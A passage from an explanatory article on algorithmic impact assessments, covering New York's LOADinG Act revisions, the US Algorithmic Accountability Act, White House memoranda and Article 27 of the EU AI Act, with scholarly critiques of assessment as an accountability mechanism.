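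Under the act, an agency whose assessment found discriminatory or biased outcomes would have to stop using both the system and any information the system had produced. Few other schemes are this strict. But the agency would be judging its own system and could lose its whole investment if it found bias, so it would have a strong reason not to find any. The act had no comment period, researcher access or procedure for challenging the assessment, any of which might have exposed a lenient assessment.

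Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 21 December 2024, and the assessment requirement was to start a year later. On 14 February 2025 she signed an amendment that removed the requirements for assessments and human review, according to the newsletter Byte Back. It instead required agencies to list the automated tools they used in employment decisions, and required the state to keep an inventory of agencies' AI systems.

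The legislature then passed another act that restored the assessments and extended them to local bodies, including school districts and fire districts. It became law on 19 December 2025, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S07599* (2025). Within weeks the Senate had before it an amendment whose first section repealed the whole article containing the restored assessments (New York State Senate, 2026). That amendment became law on 13 February 2026. Two weeks later the unofficial code at Public.Law still displayed the assessment section, so its readers may think the duty exists.

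The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* traces all four enactments and concludes that the assessment requirements were never binding on any agency. The institute, a think tank, opposes the act's job protections, which forbid agencies to use AI systems to displace workers or take over their existing duties. The legislature kept the main protections through every revision and extended them to most public employers in the state. The institute's sequence of events matches the bills, but it is less clear why the assessments were repeatedly dropped, because the governor and legislative leaders negotiated the amendments in private. The sponsor's memorandum for the first amendment mentioned concerns that some provisions were unnecessarily burdensome.

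The state inventory survives, but it gives weaker public notice than the 2018 proposal called for, since agencies do not have to list a system before acquiring it. The state was also slow to set it up. The Manhattan Institute cites an April 2025 audit in which the state comptroller found no working inventory more than a year after the state adopted its AI policy.

### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

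The best-known assessment bill in Congress, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, applies to companies. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced it in 2019. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, to make large companies assess high-risk automated systems for accuracy, fairness, bias, privacy and security. Each company would have decided whether to publish the results.

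The 2025 version covers systems used in important decisions in areas such as education, jobs, housing, credit and health care. Companies that design, develop or deploy these systems would assess their impact, keep records and send the Commission standard summaries, according to congress.wiki's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025). The Commission would publish information from the summaries in a database. PolicyRisk's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) explains that the House bill applies to companies above certain thresholds, for example $50 million in average annual receipts, and that the database would help people find out how to contest a decision, correct it or opt out. The Commission and state attorneys general could sue companies.

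Enforcement is the bill's main advantage over the 2018 proposal, which named no enforcer. The bill also covers private landlords and lenders, which AI Now's plan for public agencies did not. New York's task force had noticed the same gap when the Atlantic Plaza tenants came to it about a private building. But under the bill, a city that used a company's software to rank benefit claimants would not have to assess its own use, even if the company had to assess the product.

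Wyden introduced the current Senate bill in June 2025, and Clarke introduced the House bill that September. EPIC (2025), a privacy group that has supported the idea since 2019, endorsed the new version. The Senate bill was still in the Commerce Committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025). LegiScan lists 31 sponsors for the House bill, all Democrats. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

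### White House rules for federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, requires federal agencies to assess the impact of their own AI. The Biden administration issued the first such requirements in March 2024 in memorandum M-24-10. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, which keeps the impact assessment but drops several of the agencies' duties to the people affected.

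| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI that affects people's rights or safety | "High-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety |
| Contents of the assessment | Purpose, expected benefits, risks and data quality | Purpose, benefits, data, effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, an independent review and a signed acceptance of the risk |
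| Discrimination | Agencies must look for disparities between groups and reduce them | No separate duty |
| Public consultation | Agencies consult affected communities when rights are at stake | Agencies seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate |
| Notice to people who receive an adverse decision | Required when rights are at stake | No separate duty |
| Deadline for existing systems | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

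Under both memoranda, the agency is responsible for the assessment and does not have to publish it. The public sees an annual inventory of AI uses instead. People can seek human review of a decision that affects them, but they have no procedure for contesting the assessment. M-24-10 directed agencies not to use a system whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. This comes close to AI Now's net benefit test, although the agency itself judged whether the benefits were sufficient. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that does not meet its minimum practices.

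An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or seriously obstruct critical operations. The agency reports the waiver to the budget office and publishes a summary. Outsiders can use the summary to question the waiver, but the officer who grants it is often also responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

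Agencies listed roughly 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventory under the new memorandum, nearly 70 per cent more than the year before, according to the Manhattan Institute. The increase improves public notice, but the total is a poor guide to how many assessments agencies have completed, because an entry may be for a translation tool or meeting summariser that needs no assessment.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

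Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act, a law adopted in 2024, requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. The requirement applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits, assigning students to schools and assessing asylum claims. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supplies, are exempt.

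The organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often;
- the people and groups the system is likely to affect, and the specific harms they may suffer;
- how staff will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

Under the EU's AI Act, a public agency that uses a high-risk AI system can reuse an earlier fundamental rights impact assessment for a similar case, but must update it when the information changes. If a data protection impact assessment already covers some of the points, the new assessment only has to add the rest. The EU's AI Office is to supply a template questionnaire.

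The deployer sends the completed template to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, which goes further than the rule for data protection assessments. But the authority does not have to approve the assessment, and Article 27 does not require a deployer to abandon a system after finding serious risks. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups, but the article does not include a comment period. Anyone who believes that a deployer has broken the Act can complain to the authority.

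Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment's findings. The public can read most entries, including those for systems that screen benefit claims, but entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section without the summary. An asylum seeker therefore could not look up the findings on a system that helps to assess asylum claims.

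Article 27 was to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 27 concerns the listed uses, so public bodies must begin their assessments on the earlier date.

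## Objections to impact assessment as a means of accountability

Critics object that many impact assessment schemes require someone to describe what a system may do to people but don't require anyone to act on that description. Under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, for example, a regulator receives the assessment but does not have to approve it. Critics also object that the people who write an assessment may measure the wrong things, miss the worst effects or prefer not to look for them.

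### Impacts are not harms

Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, argue that an assessment records impacts, which are measures an institution has agreed to use as stand-ins for harms to people. The same five researchers develop the point in *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a report from the research institute Data & Society, with the example of a hiring algorithm. An assessment might measure the difference in error rates between men and women as a stand-in for the harm done when someone unfairly loses out on a job. An employer could equalise the error rates and still turn away good candidates of both sexes. Accuracy tests also miss harms that involve no error, such as when an accurate face recognition system makes people afraid to attend a protest.

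The impacts an assessment reports can differ widely from the harms people suffer. In 2018 Facebook hired a consultancy to assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar, where violence had driven more than half a million Rohingya people into Bangladesh. The consultants interviewed about 60 people and reported effects on rights such as security, privacy and standard of living, but according to Data & Society, their report never used the word "refugee".

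Institutions do need stand-ins for the effects they assess, however, because they cannot compare or limit an effect that nobody has defined. Decades of lawsuits, research and new laws expanded environmental review to cover traffic, lost habitat, damage to archaeological sites and the unequal burden on particular communities. The 2018 proposal allows for similar growth, more than Canada's fixed questionnaire does, since anyone can object during the comment period that an agency has measured the wrong thing.

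### Who can demand a change

Data & Society compared five older kinds of assessment, which deal with the environment, human rights, data protection, privacy and city budgets. All of them had ten components, and each component could fail in its own way:

| Component | What it settles | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | Which law or norm requires the assessment | The law is vague, or nobody has the money and staff to carry it out |
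| Actor and forum | Who gives the account and who judges it | Both belong to the same institution, or the forum has no power |
| Catalysing event | What triggers an assessment | Exemptions let organisations avoid it |
| Time frame | When the assessment takes place, and how often | It comes before the design is settled, or too late to change it |
| Public access | Who can read the results | Secrecy or technical language keeps people out |
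| Public consultation | Who can contribute | Participants work unpaid, or officials ignore them |
| Method | How assessors gather evidence | A checklist replaces contact with the outside world |
| Assessors | Who does the work | They lack skill, access or independence |
| Impacts | What the assessors measure | The measures leave out some harms |
| Harms and redress | What happens when the system hurts people | Nobody hears about harms the assessment missed |

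The actor and the forum matter most for accountability. In the scholar Mark Bovens's widely used definition, the actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In 2014, for example, Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. As the actor, Anadarko hired consultants to study the soil, water, wildlife and historic remains. The forum was the Bureau of Land Management, which took public comments and could have refused the permit. By contrast, Facebook had no forum for its Myanmar assessment and could choose which recommendations to follow.

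By this definition, many algorithmic impact assessment schemes provide very little accountability. A Canadian department with a Level II system must consult an outside expert, but the expert cannot demand changes and nobody outside the department has to approve the launch. The 2018 proposal does include a forum, either an oversight body or a court, but does not specify which.

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, argue that the public needs a way to hold even a strong forum to account, usually through the courts, because regulators tend to drift towards the priorities of the organisations they oversee. Suing is difficult in the United States because a plaintiff normally has to show a personal injury. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, could sue in 2021 and demand changes to the city's use of face recognition because the arrest had injured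 him. He could not have sued merely because biased training data put people like him at greater risk.

A legislature could partly remove this obstacle by giving the public the right to read assessments and contest their adequacy. Metcalf and colleagues want such rights, and the challenge stage of the 2018 proposal would come close to providing them.

### Harms that nobody foresees

Christian Sandvig, who studies algorithms at the University of Michigan, told Canada's Parliament that he feared a great many of the harms of algorithms were ones people could not foresee. In his testimony, reproduced on openparliament.ca, he said that several scandals had involved results no one would have wanted. He accepted that an assessment might have made the developers think harder and build something different, but some of the results seemed to him hard to imagine in advance.

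Sandvig worried that some harms cannot be foreseen, but did not try to count them. A harm can also easily seem unforeseeable when nobody has looked for it. In New Orleans, for example, nobody was required to check the police stop cards for racial bias.

The remedy for harms that really are unforeseeable is to keep assessing the system after launch. Watkins and colleagues explain that assessors rely on tests, design records and experience with similar systems before deployment, but can interview people and measure results afterwards. A system's uses can also change. Lenders developed credit scores to judge borrowers, but landlords now use them to choose tenants and insurers to set premiums. An assessment of the original purpose would probably have missed both later uses.

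In principle, the 2018 proposal addresses harms that appear after deployment fairly well, through researcher access and renewed assessments. Neither helps the people the system harms before those later reviews. Still, the early assessment makes a later one easier because it records what the designers chose and why, which investigators need to know to work out why a complex system went wrong.

### Assessors with an interest in the result

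The organisation that knows most about a system usually also wants to sell or use it. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the law professor Andrew Selbst expects that many such organisations, if legally required to assess themselves, will treat the assessment as paperwork.

In a draft of the article, Selbst draws on Lauren Edelman's research on how US employers responded to discrimination law. The law was vague about what it required, so employers set up personnel offices, appointed diversity officers and ran training. These measures often did little to reduce discrimination, but judges came to treat them as evidence of compliance. Managers also preferred to talk about diversity, which they could defend as good for business. Ari Waldman found a similar pattern in privacy law.

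Impact assessment meets the same conditions, because the rules must be flexible enough to cover many systems and the people applying them have other priorities. Selbst writes mainly about companies, but he notes that public agencies also reinterpret their duties to suit their main mission. Corriveau's hope that assessments would limit the Canadian state's legal liability is a mild example. Metcalf and colleagues point out that a company can be liable for ignoring a danger it knew about, which may even give it a reason not to look for one.

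Selbst criticises the Canadian AIA for its many yes-or-no questions and drop-down menus. A department says whether its system uses personal information and picks who collected the training data from a list, but readers do not learn why it chose those data or what it expected them to do. Selbst would ask designers to describe their sources and explain their choices. He also cites a satirical paper by Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin, who invented an algorithm for selecting elderly people to turn into food and showed that it could pass checks for fairness, accountability and transparency, none of which covered whether anyone should be doing this at all.

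Selbst nevertheless wants governments to require assessments. One purpose is to make designers consider social effects early, which he thinks will work only in organisations that already care about those effects. Another is to record what designers decided and why. Selbst argues that this record is useful even when compliance is incomplete, because regulators and researchers can learn from it and write better rules later. Legislators who want to regulate these systems directly often do not yet know which design decisions cause problems.

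Selbst makes a persuasive case for a modest version of the idea. He accepts that some technologies, such as face recognition, may need stricter rules straight away, and he does not claim that assessments are the best possible regulation. He also sees a risk that a legislature that passes a weak measure will not return to the subject.

The record must also contain something useful. The Canadian analysis that helped immigration lawyers did, but much of the visa triage assessment did not.

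### Procedure without power

Even an honest and thorough assessment may change nothing. The National Environmental Policy Act, the US law behind environmental impact statements, requires federal agencies to study a project's effects but not to avoid them. Congress wrote ambitious goals into the act, including "productive harmony" between people and nature, but in 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the act was essentially procedural.

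The court went further on 29 May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved a railway in Utah's Uinta Basin after preparing an environmental impact statement. An appeals court threw out the statement and the approval because the board had not fully examined the foreseeable effects, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of NEPA Review*. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0. Buffa, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *US Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Review Under NEPA*, explain that the board did not have to consider the oil drilling at one end of the line or the refining at the other.

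The Supreme Court held that courts owe agencies substantial deference in cases under the National Environmental Policy Act, and that an agency need not study other projects separate in time and place. It called the act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as quoted in Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

The decision interprets one environmental law and does not bind a city that writes its own rules for software, but it shows a risk in copying the federal model. If courts read an algorithmic law the same way, a police force could assess the accuracy of a risk score and leave out what prosecutors later do with it. A judge would ask whether the omission was reasonable, and would probably defer to the police.

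Reisman and colleagues intended their right of challenge to be able to keep a system out of use. A court cannot do that if it checks only whether the agency followed the required steps. Selbst suggests writing minimum outcomes into the law, in terms concrete enough to leave a judge little to interpret. The first version of New York State's LOADinG Act included a similar rule for biased outcomes, but that rule never took effect.

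Procedural requirements can still have some effect, however. The Cato Institute complains in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that lower courts had turned the environmental act into "a powerful tool to defeat major infrastructure projects". Opponents of projects would hardly have kept using the act if it had achieved nothing, although Cato also notes that the Supreme Court has never decided a case in their favour. Data & Society cites the Dakota Access oil pipeline, where a court found the environmental review inadequate. A judge ordered the pipeline to shut down in 2020, but an appeals court let the oil keep flowing.

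Such leverage may not reach the people most at risk. Data & Society cites research on environmental reviews that overlooked the effects on the people living closest to dangerous facilities. These reviews also did not properly consider other sites, which made land near minority neighbourhoods look like the only option. Watkins and colleagues see a similar danger in weighing harms against benefits, because small gains for many people can seem to justify severe harm to a few. AI Now's test of net benefit to the affected communities is better on this point than a test of benefit to the whole public, but only if someone other than the agency applies it.

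### Participation, skill and the forms themselves

Many people lack the time and knowledge to take part in public comment, which is meant to correct an agency's blind spots. Data & Society argues that organisers should recognise participants' work and sometimes pay for it. Officials can also hold a consultation because the law requires it and then ignore the results. Watkins and colleagues argue more generally that letting people take part does not make an agency accountable to them. They add that opponents can flood a badly designed comment procedure to discredit it, and that a consultation may expose a vulnerable community's weaknesses to people who would exploit them.

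Selbst regards public involvement as essential but finds no workable plan for it in the proposals he reviewed. A single comment period allows little discussion, and community groups often lack the technical and legal expertise for a formal procedure. The usual answer is to fund these groups and give them technical help. The experience of New York City's task force suggests that agencies should consult people about particular systems, but they would still need to pay for the consultation.

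The staff who fill in the forms may struggle too. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tested three forms on 38 students in a university AI ethics course. The forms came from the Canadian government, the US government's council of chief information officers and Microsoft. The students worked in teams of three or four, whose members played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users. Each team assessed one of two imaginary products, a lifelike general-purpose video chatbot or a version that interviewed job applicants. The exercise took place in a single 80-minute class in March 2023, and the students answered a questionnaire before and after it.

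Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product. On a five-point scale, the students' average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, while their excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. They also assigned more responsibility to machine learning experts, with the largest increase among those who used the Canadian form. Some students listed effects that nobody in the class had mentioned beforehand, such as job losses. This is slight evidence against Sandvig's pessimism, since some harms go unforeseen only because nobody has asked about them.

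The students tended to identify the concerns their forms covered. Five who used Microsoft's form added stereotyping to their main concerns, and no one else did. Several who used the US government form became worried about children, and only that form had a question about them. As critics of fixed questionnaires would expect, assessors may therefore miss harms that a form leaves out.

Some of the students could not understand how the Canadian form calculated its score, and one noticed that it gave credit for having a procedure without specifying what the procedure should contain. Others lacked the legal knowledge to answer the questions, or did not know enough about a product that existed only as an idea. This last problem matters for AI Now's proposal because agencies would assess a system before committing to it. The forms also worked poorly for the general-purpose chatbot, because its effects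 depended on what people used it for.

Johnson and Heidari call their evidence preliminary and did not test for statistical significance. Every team filled in a form, so the study had no comparison group of students who simply discussed the product for an hour. The study also measured opinions, so it cannot show whether an official with a budget and a deadline would change a real system, or whether the change would help anyone. The 2026 studies of Canada's visa assessment and AI Register do not show this either.

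### AI Now's later view

AI Now has become more sceptical of checking systems one at a time. *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits*, part of its 2023 Landscape report on the power of large technology companies, argued that audits should not be the main response to harmful AI, because they leave those companies' power intact and may strengthen it. In the Landscape report, AI Now preferred firm limits on harmful practices and wanted companies to show that their products do no harm, instead of leaving regulators and the public to find the damage afterwards.

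Some of AI Now's 2023 position was already in its 2018 report, in which Reisman and colleagues put the burden of justification on agencies and worried about relying on unpaid auditors. The larger change is in who decides whether a system's benefits outweigh its harms, and when. In 2018 AI Now left that decision to each agency, subject to challenge. By 2023 it wanted lawmakers to rule out certain uses in advance, however favourable an assessment might be.
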